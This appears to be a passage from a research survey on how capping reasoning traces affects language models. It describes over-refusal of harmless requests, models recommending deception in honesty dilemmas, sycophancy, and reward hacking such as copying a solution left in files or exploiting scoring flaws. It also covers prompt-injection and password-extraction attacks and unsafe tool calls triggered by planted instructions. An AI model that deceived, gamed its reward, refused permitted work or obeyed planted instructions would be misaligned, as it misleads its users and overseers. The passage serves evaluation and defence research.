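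In one of these runs, the model was calculating the chance that a lottery winner had won the grand prize. It had already found that 115 draws win a prize and one of them wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. After the request to hurry, it stopped checking, wrote out the same counts and simplified the final fraction to 1/105.

A hard cap cannot cause panic in this sense, because the researcher, not the model, decides when the thinking ends. A stop phrase that cites limited time, like Qwen3's, might still make the model rush its answer. Both panic and leaking distort a study, since a panicking model uses less reasoning than the researcher allowed and a leaking model uses more.

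### A second end-of-thinking token

Some models keep reasoning after the software inserts an end-of-thinking token, then produce another one themselves. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted how often models produced this second token. They tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B, and QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, and the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions.

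Most of the cuts came from two early-exit methods, which use trial answers to determine when to stop the reasoning. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait", and stops the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds 0.95. DynaSoR prompts for one every 256 tokens and stops the reasoning when three in a row agree. Unlike a hard cap, these methods cut the reasoning when the model already seems to have an answer.

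The share of runs with a second token, averaged over the five tests, ranged from 1.3% to 33.9%:

| Model | DEER (%) | DynaSoR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

The second token never appeared when a model had ended its own trace. With R1-Distill-14B and DEER on MATH-500, it was rare when the cut removed less than 20% of the trace and appeared in about 40% of runs when the cut removed 90% to 100%.

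Some runs reached a fixed limit before either method stopped them, so they show what happens after a real hard cap. For R1-Distill-14B, 13.4% of these runs in the DEER experiments and 17.7% in the DynaSoR experiments had a second token. Qwen3-14B had none. Few runs reached the limit because it was high, about 9,800 tokens for most of the models. A cap of 512 tokens would remove a larger share of most traces, so it would probably cause more leakage in the models prone to it.

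The text before the second end-of-thinking token looks like reasoning. In the affected AIME runs of R1-Distill-14B with DEER, the median answer had 4,674 tokens before this second token and 463 after it. "Wait" typically appeared 22 times in the first part and not at all in the second. The models also often wrote a boxed result just before the second token, as they do at the end of a normal trace.

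Koh and colleagues then compared the length of the leaked part with the number of reasoning tokens the cut had saved. Across 168 runs of R1-Distill-14B with DEER, the correlation was 0.67, which suggests the model was finishing reasoning it would otherwise have done in the trace. But the runs came from all five tests, and differences in difficulty between the tests could explain part of the correlation, because hard problems tend to need more reasoning both before and after a cut.

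A low rate of second tokens doesn't prove that reasoning stopped. Without any trace, Qwen3-14B never produced a second token, but its answers averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 after a full trace. The prompt asked the models to reason step by step, so they may have been following that instruction. The two studies also found opposite patterns for model size. Among the distilled models, the 14-billion-parameter version produced a second token far more often than the small one, while Wu and colleagues, who measured answer length, found more leakage in smaller models. The studies used different models and measured leakage differently, so neither settles whether size matters.

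### Increasing attention to the inserted token

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were paying too little attention to the inserted token. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the calculation. It computes these weights from raw scores:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s_j*) / Σ exp(*s_k*),

where the sum runs over all the earlier tokens. The researchers added a constant, α, to the raw score of the inserted end-of-thinking token while the model wrote its answer. If the token's original weight was *w*, its new weight is

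*w* · exp(α) / (1 − *w* + *w* · exp(α)).

With α = 4, a weight of 0.1% becomes about 5.2%. The trace stays the same, so any difference in the answer comes from the change in attention.

For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, adding a constant to the inserted end-of-thinking token reduced the share of runs with a second end-of-thinking token from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer from 1,252 to 667 tokens. Adding the same constant to the token that opens the thinking block, or to one ten positions before the cut, had no clear effect. Adding it to the token just before the inserted one made leakage more common. The effect therefore seems specific to the end-of-thinking token rather than a general result of disturbing the model's attention.

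The intervention had less effect on QwQ-32B, where the rate fell from 33.9% to 28.0% with α = 2. That model produced a second token in 60.3% of runs even when it started with an empty thinking block. Koh and colleagues think it has learned to write this way, and that more attention to the inserted token cannot change that.

### How much the leaked reasoning contributed

If leaked reasoning helps the model reach its answer, stopping it should lower accuracy. Among the R1-Distill-14B runs that originally had a second token, the intervention lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH-500 (12 fewer correct answers in 99 runs) and from 84.1% to 68.2% on GSM8K (seven fewer in 44). GPQA-Diamond had one fewer correct answer in 18 runs, and accuracy didn't change on the two competitions, which had 17 affected runs between them. Koh and colleagues conclude that the continuation partly makes up for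 the reasoning that the cut removed.

The grouping of the runs probably exaggerates the loss. A run counted as affected only if the model resumed its reasoning and then closed it again, usually after reaching a result. Runs that resumed and never finished went into the comparison group. With this model and method, 41 answers across the five tests contained "Wait" and hit the token limit without a second closing token. Most of those were presumably wrong, so shortening them could hardly lower accuracy. This may also explain why accuracy in the comparison group rose from 86.3% to 89.5% on MATH-500 and from 91.5% to 93.7% on GSM8K.

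On all 500 MATH-500 problems, accuracy was almost the same with the intervention (87.6%) as without it (87.4%), and on GSM8K it rose from 91.2% to 92.9% with the intervention. The experiment therefore does not show that leakage raises accuracy overall. Some runs evidently needed the leaked reasoning to reach the right answer, while others went wrong during it or ran out of tokens.

Leakage may matter more after an ordinary cap than in these experiments, where the model usually had a confident answer before the cut. Koh and colleagues found that a second token was more common when the trial answer at the cut was wrong, appearing in 76.6% of those cases for QwQ-32B on MATH-500. A low cap stops many traces before they contain any answer, and those runs leave the most reasoning unfinished.

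### The reasoning a model actually receives

Because of leakage, the cap can differ greatly from the dose, meaning the amount of reasoning the model actually does before it answers. Koh and colleagues measured the length of traces and answers separately. Their averages over the five tests give these totals:

| Model and condition | Trace tokens | Answer tokens | Total | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
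| QwQ-32B, empty trace | 0 | 4,794 | 4,794 | 79.7 |
| QwQ-32B, DynaSoR | 2,092 | 2,055 | 4,147 | 84.2 |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 2,707 | 2,282 | 4,989 | 83.2 |
| QwQ-32B, full trace | 4,868 | 636 | 5,504 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B, empty trace | 0 | 1,004 | 1,004 | 57.7 |
| R1-Distill-14B, DynaSoR | 2,284 | 1,761 | 4,045 | 74.0 |
| R1-Distill-14B, DEER | 3,262 | 1,252 | 4,514 | 73.3 |
| R1-Distill-14B, full trace | 4,156 | 547 | 4,703 | 76.9 |

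QwQ-32B scored only 3.4 points higher with a full trace of almost 5,000 tokens than with an empty one, but it wrote nearly as much in total both times, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much reasoning helps. For R1-Distill-14B, total output differed more than fourfold between those two conditions, and accuracy differed by 19 points. For this model, DynaSoR shortened the trace by 45% but the whole output by only 14%.

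Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of graphs that plot accuracy against thinking tokens, including those from Qwen3's developers and NVIDIA. These graphs assume that answers are short and nearly constant in length. If cutting the thinking early makes answers longer, the model reasons more at low caps than the graph shows, and the effect of reasoning looks smaller than it is. A study of lying or refusal could therefore find no effect from the cap because the model did most of the missing reasoning in its answer.

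A better graph would count every token before the model first states its final answer:

dose = tokens kept in the trace + tokens between the cut and the final answer.

This leaves out explanations that come after the answer, like the one for Caroline's age. The totals in the table include these explanations and so overstate the dose, especially after a full trace.

Sorting individual runs by dose would bring back the problem of comparing long and short traces, because the researcher sets the cap but not how much reasoning leaks past it. Researchers can avoid this by grouping the runs by cap and plotting each group's average result against its average dose.

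### Stricter endings

A stricter ending brings the dose closer to the cap. Koh and colleagues tried several on the same DEER traces from R1-Distill-14B, with these averages over the five tests:

| What follows or precedes the cut | Runs with a second token (%) | Answer tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-thinking token only | 16.3 | 1,252 | 73.3 |
| Another end-of-thinking token | 4.4 | 761 | 73.3 |
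| A sentence announcing the final answer, before the token | 0.1 | 444 | 74.6 |
| The start of a boxed answer, after the token | 1.6 | 136 | 74.2 |
| A ban on further end-of-thinking tokens | 0.0 | 2,189 | 69.4 |

The second token is an unreliable measure by itself, because the ban reduced the count to zero by design, but answers grew by about 75% and accuracy fell.

The boxed format left little room for reasoning but did not lower accuracy here, although a fixed format did lower it in the mathematics tests of Wu and colleagues. This is probably because DEER waits until the model is confident of an answer, so the format only has to extract it. Cutting at a fixed point also stops some traces before the model has an answer, and the same format then makes it guess.

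A model can keep reasoning in a free answer, which leaves the total amount of reasoning uncertain. A strict answer format controls that amount more closely but interrupts the reasoning more harshly. If the model lies equally often with both, neither the leaked reasoning nor the strict format is likely to explain the rate.

If a model keeps reasoning in its answer after its thinking is closed, a limit on the answer's length can cut it off before it gives a final answer. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 525 long reasoning traces and tested it on GSM8K with limits of 256 tokens for thinking and 512 for the answer. About 75% of its responses reached a token limit. In some, the model kept correcting itself after it was asked for a final answer and stopped mid-sentence.

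### Models trained on shortened traces

Developers can train a model to answer properly after a cut. Tarunokusumo and Cunha trained theirs further, rewarding short correct answers and penalizing incomplete ones. Its accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points, and it used 41.8% fewer tokens.

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes fine-tuning on examples in which the developers cut the reasoning to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens but kept the original final answer. Before this training, the model compensated for low caps by writing longer answers, and it often produced a second end-of-thinking token. Both problems disappeared after the training. NVIDIA's software also avoids cutting in the middle of a line by waiting up to 500 tokens past the cap for the next line break, so the actual limit can be well above the stated one.

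This training may also change how the model arrives at an answer. The original answer was based on the full trace, but the model learns to give it after seeing only the beginning. It may learn to do the missing steps without writing them out, or to confidently state an answer that its visible reasoning doesn't support. In either case, the output would look cleaner but wouldn't show how a model without this training behaves when cut off.

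Training can also change the reasoning before the cut. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) sets separate limits for the trace and the answer during reinforcement learning. When a trace reaches its limit, the software closes it and the model must answer from what it has. The paper reports that this encourages the model to put informative reasoning earlier. The first 500 tokens of its trace may therefore contain much more of the solution than those of a model without this training.

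*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Just-Enough Thinking (JET), a method that trains a model to stop reasoning earlier by itself. The researchers first cut traces from a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and inserted a sentence stating that the model had enough information to answer. The model kept over 90% of its correct answers with three quarters of the trace, about 75% with half, and nearly 50% with a quarter. During training, JET mixes such shortened traces with complete ones and gives higher rewards to shorter correct responses. On a set of Olympiad problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy then rose by 4.6% and its outputs shrank by 46.3%.

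These methods limit how far a result from one model applies to another. A cap of 1,000 tokens may interrupt most runs of an ordinary model, while a model trained with JET would finish more of its runs before the cap. A model trained on Nemotron's shortened traces may be cut off as often as the ordinary model, but it has practised answering from such traces. If the Nemotron-trained model lies less than QwQ-32B under the same cap, the difference could come from that practice, QwQ's leaked reasoning or a real difference in honesty.

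A cap can improve a model's results by ending runs that have gone wrong. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports that a reasoning limit of 13,000 tokens, with up to 1,024 more to finish, raised a model's score on a visual mathematics test from 80.3 to 82.8. The developers suggest that the limit may have stopped repetitive loops and needlessly long reasoning. A model that rarely gets stuck would not improve in this way.

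Training on shortened traces doesn't guarantee that a model will stop reasoning when its thinking is closed, either. NVIDIA trained the whole Nemotron 3 family to work with reasoning limits (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). For the smallest model, the developers cut a random 3% of the training traces to various lengths (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). Yet when Wu and colleagues closed that model's thinking early, they still found reasoning in its answers.

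## Honesty, refusal and robustness under capped reasoning

Most of the experiments so far used questions with one correct answer, which a model may not find without enough reasoning. A model can lie or refuse a request without calculating anything, so it is less clear what it loses when a cap cuts its reasoning short. Four studies cut traces and then recorded whether models favoured honesty, refused harmful requests or resisted attacks. Only one of them compared different token caps, and it also extended traces that ended early.

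### Dilemmas in which honesty costs money

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest option that carries a penalty and a deceptive one. In one dilemma, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis. The narrator can credit the teammate and lose a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, or accept the praise in silence. The researchers wrote a set of such dilemmas, called DoubleBind, and added similar penalties to an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. They tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, mainly chat versions without a trained thinking block.

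For an immediate answer, the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A and B right after the dilemma. For a reasoned answer, they told the model to deliberate first, then asked for a decision and compared the same two probabilities. They asked for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of deliberation, or did not specify a length.

The immediate answers favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often as the cost rose. Deliberation made the honest option more likely in all three families, and longer deliberation generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed reasoning model from Google, also became more honest when it reasoned, but its low, medium and high settings gave almost the same result.

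Interruption can't explain this finding, because the model ended its own deliberation at roughly the requested length, but the request itself might. When the researchers told a model to deliberate but forced an answer before it had written anything, the instruction alone was often enough to turn a deceptive answer into an honest one. They checked this only on dilemmas where deliberation changed the answer. Asking for 64 sentences may also signal that the question deserves care. The researchers could use a hard cap to separate the effect of the request from the effect of the deliberation's length. They would cut a 64-sentence deliberation after four sentences and compare the forced answer with the one given after a requested four-sentence deliberation. If the cut version were more honest, the request would explain part of the difference in honesty.

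When answering immediately, the models also tended to choose whichever option came last. Deliberation weakened this bias, and honesty rose more when the deceptive option was last, so part of the gain comes from correcting a fault in the readout. But honesty also rose in nearly every comparison where the honest option was last, so the bias cannot explain the whole effect.

The study measures what a model recommends, which may differ from what it would do itself. Some of the recommended lies are also kind. In one dilemma, a babysitter has fed a hungry child a chicken sandwich against the wishes of the child's vegetarian parents. The parents then ask whether the babysitter or the child ate it. Gemma 3 27B recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, mainly to protect the child.

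### Deceptive answers that don't last

Yuan and colleagues also applied early answering to these deliberations, forcing a choice between A and B at every sentence boundary. They then divided each trace into segments in which the answers were all honest or all deceptive. They used traces generated without a requested length and kept only the cases where the immediate and reasoned answers differed, with equal numbers changing in each direction.

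Honest segments were longer than deceptive ones, and traces that ended in deception switched between honesty and deception more often. Honest answers also appeared earlier and settled sooner. The researchers conclude that deception is metastable, meaning that small disturbances can dislodge it. They argue that honest answers occupy a larger region of the model's internal states than deceptive ones, so generating more text tends to move the model toward honesty, regardless of the text's content.

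The difference in segment length is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it mostly reflects that the forced answers were honest more often. Honest and deceptive segments alternate, so their numbers within a trace differ by at most one. If a trace has 20 forced answers, 15 honest and 5 deceptive, in two segments of each kind, the honest segments average 7.5 sentences and the deceptive ones 2.5, the same three-to-one ratio as the answers.

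Similar arithmetic applies to another of their tests, in which they sampled five deliberations per dilemma and found that deceptive first answers flipped more often than honest ones. When two samples come from the same prompt, "honest, then deceptive" is as likely as "deceptive, then honest". Therefore

share honest × flip rate of honest answers = share deceptive × flip rate of deceptive answers.

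If 80% of answers are honest and 10% of those flip, 40% of the deceptive ones must flip to keep the honest share at 80%, whatever the model's internal states look like. The researchers could reply that honesty is common because the honest region is larger. That may be true, but then the flip rates give no information beyond how common honesty is.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why traces that ended in deception switched sides more often. They may have come from closer dilemmas, where a model switches more and is also more likely to choose the option it usually rejects.

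It is also unclear whether the model wavers when its reasoning is not cut off. Gemma usually lists the advantages and disadvantages of each option before deciding. If it is forced to answer right after listing the advantages of lying, its answer may simply follow from that list, much as the brief reversals that Datta and colleagues found may follow from the latest sentence. The switches would then reflect the order in which Gemma lists its points, and it might never have given those answers without the cut.

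A test without forced answers gives some idea of how well the text itself predicts the decision. The researchers cut off Gemma 3 27B's deliberations just before the decision and had Gemini 3 Flash predict the outcome. Gemini predicted correctly for about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty and 53% of those that ended in deception. The researchers describe the second figure as chance level and conclude that the text is a poor guide to deception. But half the sample was honest, and Gemini wrongly predicted deception for only about 3% of that half, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time (53 out of 56). It seems to have predicted honesty by default when the text was balanced, rather than guessing.

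The most direct evidence for the geometric account needs no cuts. The researchers took the model's internal states at the end of two deliberations with the same outcome and moved from one state to the other in small steps. They counted how often the probability of the shared answer stayed above 50% all the way:

| Model | Pairs of honest traces (%) | Pairs of deceptive traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 100 |
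| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 100 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100 | 49.7 |

Deceptive states look fragmented in two of the models. In the other two, a difference appeared only when the researchers added random noise. The model whose segment lengths the paper plots, Gemma 3 4B, is in this second group, so its shorter deceptive segments may have a cause other than fragmentation.

Another test added noise to the model's activations at every step of deliberation, and deceptive answers again flipped more than honest ones. Adding noise once before an immediate answer had no clear effect in most cases. The deliberation test had a cap of 512 tokens, whereas the full traces in the prediction test averaged 1,237 words. Many of the answers may therefore come from unfinished deliberations, and the result might change without the cap.

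### Predicting a refusal from the first token

A model can also respond to a harmful request in two main ways, by refusing or complying. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful requests, worded to get past safety training, and 2,885 harmless requests that look suspicious. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful requests and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B was far more cautious, complying with 26.5% of the harmful requests and refusing 44.9% of the harmless ones.

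The software closed any trace that reached 16,384 tokens and made the model answer. At most 0.88% of runs reached this cap, so the cap could not have changed the overall refusal rates by a full percentage point.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the probe ranked the refused one higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself was almost no help in predicting refusal. Most of the signal appeared near the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

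As with the probes in *Reasoning Theater*, predicting the outcome doesn't prove that it is already settled. The probe also can't explain why the same request sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer, because when two runs on that request begin with the same word, the model's internal state at that word is the same and the probe makes the same prediction for both.

To find out what the rest of the trace contributes, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per request and cut each at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its natural length. They forced eight final answers from each cut and from the full trace. If *q* is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of disagreement is

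4*q*(1 − *q*),

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With seven refusals out of eight, it is about 0.44. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts. The researchers conclude that later thinking rarely changes the course set by the opening.

This measure can't establish that by itself, because it compares answers from the same cut only with each other, not with those after the full trace. If all eight answers complied after the 20% cut and all eight refused after the full trace, the disagreement would be zero at both points, even though the later reasoning had reversed the outcome.

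Two other tests in the paper are better evidence. In one, the researchers ran each request 32 times with thinking and 32 times without. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. In the other, they had language models label each sentence in the traces as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once. The researchers cut the trace before and after each switch and forced 100 answers at each point. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers. About three quarters of the switches happened when at least 95% of the forced answers already agreed.

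In the second test, the researchers treat the two points identically, so the cut itself is unlikely to explain a difference between them. The test also shows that reasoning occasionally matters. When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time.

The researchers also plotted refusals against the share of the trace they kept. With more of the trace, most of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious with both. Forcing models to think past their natural stopping point changed little. Qwen3-8B also complied more often with thinking turned on than with it off. Alibaba trained this model to answer after an empty thinking block, so turning thinking off doesn't interrupt it. Its higher refusal rate at early cuts therefore probably reflects less reasoning rather than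 the interruption.

Inserted words can have a much larger effect than length. The researchers tested a defence that interrupts the trace up to three times to insert a question about whether the request might be harmful. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 32.5% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 44.9%. In Qwen3-8B, compliance with harmful requests fell much less, from 86.9% to 80.8%. The usual stop phrases don't mention harm, but the result shows that inserted text can still affect refusals after the first token. Anyone who caps reasoning in a refusal study should therefore check whether different stop phrases give different rates.

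### Following a refusal sentence by sentence

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, compared different traces for the same request, which a first-token probe cannot do. Their models wrote five traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests and five answers after each trace. The researchers left out traces that did not finish within the token limit. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific and convincing help. The table gives the average standard deviation of these scores, first over all the answers to a request and then over answers that share a trace:

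| Model | Same request | Same request and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Answers varied less once the trace was fixed, so whether the model refuses depends partly on which trace it happens to write. The low figures for GPT-OSS-20B in the first column show that its outcome was nearly always the same for a given request, which left little variation for the trace to explain.

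The researchers then looked for the point in a trace where the outcome settles. They chose requests for which some traces led to refusal and others to compliance, but any one trace almost always led to the same result. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish the trace and answer ten times from each cut.

This method, called resampling, avoids the interruption problem because the model continues reasoning and ends the trace itself. It shows how strongly the text so far determines the model's final answer, whereas a forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop now. For example, a model might comply whenever researchers force an answer after the third sentence but refuse every time they let it continue.

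On 32 such requests, the outcome for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was often settled after the first sentence of the trace, while for GPT-OSS-20B it settled gradually. Small differences in the opening could change the distilled model's outcome. In traces about identity theft, its average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.98 when the trace began by trying to work out how someone might commit it, and 0 when the trace began by noting that someone was asking how to do so. The same openings gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same larger model.

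Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate deliberation without its full function. Their sentence-by-sentence test covered only one distilled model and one trained by reinforcement learning, and the two also differ in size, so the cause is uncertain.

Most of the seeming disagreement between the two refusal studies about whether reasoning matters comes from the requests they examined. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, and for most of them the outcome hardly depended on the trace. The sentence-by-sentence results come from requests chosen because the trace did affect the outcome. Refusals by GPT-OSS-20B, which appears in both studies, can be highly predictable on average and still form gradually in the few cases where the model might either refuse or comply.

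### What a cap can change when the decision comes early

If the request alone determines whether a model refuses, removing reasoning makes no difference, and any change in refusals under a cap must come from the stop phrase, the closed thinking block or the answer format. Researchers could use such requests as a control, choosing ones that the model refuses in every run, both uncapped and with thinking turned off. Uncapped refusals aren't enough because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model may work out each time that it should refuse. If the model starts complying with these requests when its trace is cut, the interruption is the likely cause.

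If the opening sentence decides the outcome, as it often did for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the selected requests, caps of 200 and 2,000 tokens should give the same refusal rate. Reasoning could still matter despite this flat curve, because all of its influence would come before the lowest cap. Caps of a few hundred tokens would help measure the effect of reasoning only on requests where the outcome forms gradually, and averaging over all requests may hide that effect.

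A cap might also make a model less useful to a criminal without making it refuse more often. The judge in the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues multiplies a refusal score of 0 or 1 by the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing the answer is. A model that complies after a cut may give vaguer instructions and so get a lower score. The judge also counts an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, so empty answers after a cut would make the model look safer. Researchers who cap reasoning should therefore report refusals, empty answers and the quality of harmful answers separately.

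### Longer reasoning as a defence against attacks

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested twelve open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters at budgets from 100 to 16,000 thinking tokens. They used budget forcing from *s1*, adding "Final Answer:" after cutting a trace and extending traces that would have ended before reaching the budget.

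The study covers three settings. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document the model has to process, and a robust model ignores it. In prompt extraction, a user tries to get the model to reveal a password from its confidential instructions. In the third setting, a user directly asks for something harmful, and the model should refuse.

Robustness to prompt injection and password extraction generally rose with the token budget. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted instructions at 100 tokens and about 75% at 16,000, while the share of passwords it protected rose from about 60% to about 80%. The refusal rate for harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed near 70% throughout. This fits the refusal studies, since even 100 tokens usually include the opening of the trace.

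The authors attribute the gains to instructions in their prompts, such as an order to ignore any commands in the document. A model with more room to reason can notice and apply these rules. This explanation is plausible, but budget forcing makes it hard to confirm. The software must have cut off nearly every trace at the left end of each curve (100 tokens) and prolonged many at the right end (16,000 tokens), because few of these tasks need that much reasoning. The paper doesn't report how many runs were cut off or prolonged, or what the models did without any intervention.

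The researchers could separate the groups by recording each trace's natural length. They could then measure the effect of cutting at budgets below that length and the effect of prolonging at budgets above it. Ri and colleagues found that prolonging a trace hardly affects refusals, but we can't infer from this whether it helps a model ignore planted instructions.

The interruption could also make the models look less robust at low budgets. In one example, the main task is to explain a law on corporate accounting, and the planted instruction is to say what books are mainly made of. "Final Answer:" fits a one-word reply such as "paper" better than it fits a legal explanation. A model cut off after 100 tokens might follow the planted instruction because of that phrase, even if it would have ignored the instruction after finishing a short trace.

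Reasoning leakage could have a similar effect. If QwQ-32B kept reasoning in its answer after a 100-token cap, as it did after an empty trace, it might mention the password while considering whether to reveal it. That would count as a disclosure, but with a larger budget the same sentence would stay in the trace and not lower the score. The phrase "Final Answer:" should limit such leakage, but one would need to check the length and content of the answers to know how well it worked.

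### When the trace itself counts

Wu, Xiang and colleagues then scored the traces instead of the answers, and the trend reversed. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, robustness to injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, and robustness to extraction fell by roughly 60 points. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

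Much of this reversal follows from the way the measure works. A trace fails if it contains forbidden text anywhere, and adding more text can't remove what is already there. If each new token has a probability *p* of introducing forbidden text, the probability of failure after *L* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

With *p* = 0.0001, this probability is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. So if a researcher cuts one trace at several points, its failure rate can only stay the same or rise with length. An increase was therefore almost certain, and the experiments measure its size.

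How much this matters depends on who can read the trace. A password in a visible trace has leaked, even if the model mentioned it only to decide against revealing it. Dangerous instructions in a trace can also help a user whose request the model finally refuses. But the authors acknowledge that a planted instruction that appears only in the trace does little harm if the attacker wants to change the final answer. For visible traces, a cap reduces exposure by leaving less text to read, regardless of how the model would have behaved with a shorter natural trace.

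Reasoning can also include actions. The researchers told models that they could call outside software while thinking, and hid instructions in the input to trigger unsafe calls. As the budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, Phi-4-Reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87%. A cap can prevent unsafe calls here because a model that stops earlier has fewer chances to make them. But the experiment only simulated the calls, and it counted only those in the trace. If a model made an unsafe call in its answer after the cut, this measure would miss it and the cap would look more protective than it was.

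### Sycophancy, lies and harmful actions

Few studies use hard caps to examine sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Two papers from 2026 look at how sycophancy relates to reasoning, but they don't compare caps. *Talked Out of the Truth* tested models that handle images and found only a weak link between trace length and sycophancy, positive in some models and conditions and negative in others. The traces ran to their natural length, so cutting them short could still have an effect. For example, if models reason longer on questions where they are easily swayed, that could hide a benefit of reasoning.

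*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) examined what models write before they agree or disagree with a user about medical questions. Most of the models had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, and GPT-OSS-120B had 8,192. The researchers labelled each sentence of the traces and found that, in multi-turn conversations, models spent about 24% of their reasoning checking the user's evidence. If that checking comes late in a trace, a cap could remove it and make the model more likely to give in. Researchers could test this by forcing answers just before and just after the checking sentences, as Ri and colleagues did with switches between refusal and compliance.

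The evidence on deception is also narrow. Yuan and colleagues measured whether a model recommends a lie to someone else, so their results don't show whether capping reasoning affects how often a model lies to its own user or hides a mistake. The attack experiments cover simulated software calls prompted by an outsider, but not sabotage or other harmful actions that a model starts on its own. An agent may also produce a separate trace before each action. Capping each trace could change what the agent finds out, and so which choices it faces later, so a test with a single question and a single trace would not predict the result.

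## Early answers as a test for reward hacking

Forced answers can also help detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might copy a solution that someone left in its files. A reader can catch this if the trace mentions the copying, but the trace may look like ordinary problem-solving. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than doing the task, so a model that exploits one should be able to get its reward long before its written reasoning justifies the answer.

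### Scoring a single run

TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) scores one finished run at a time. The researcher cuts the trace at several percentages of its length and, after each cut, closes the thinking block, opens an answer tag and lets the model answer. On a mathematics problem, the model answers five times, and the share of answers that earn the reward estimates the expected reward at that cut. On a coding problem, it writes one program, and the estimate is the share of test cases the program passes. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of expected reward against the percentage of the trace kept.

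Here are three invented runs, with the expected reward at each cut:

| Run | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, hard problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.325 |
| Hacking, hard problem | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 |
| Honest, easy problem | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.900 |

The areas come from the same straight-line calculation as in the early-answering example. If the threshold for flagging a run were 0.45, TRACE would clear the first run and flag the other two, but flagging the last one would be a mistake.

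Lanham and colleagues' same-answer curve records whether a forced answer matches the final one, while TRACE records whether it earns the reward. If only one answer earns the reward and the run ends with it, the two curves are identical. They differ when a flaw in the scoring program makes many answers acceptable. Suppose the program accepts any negative number, and a model's forced answers are −3, −20 and −8 before it ends on −22. All three earn the reward, though none matches the final answer.

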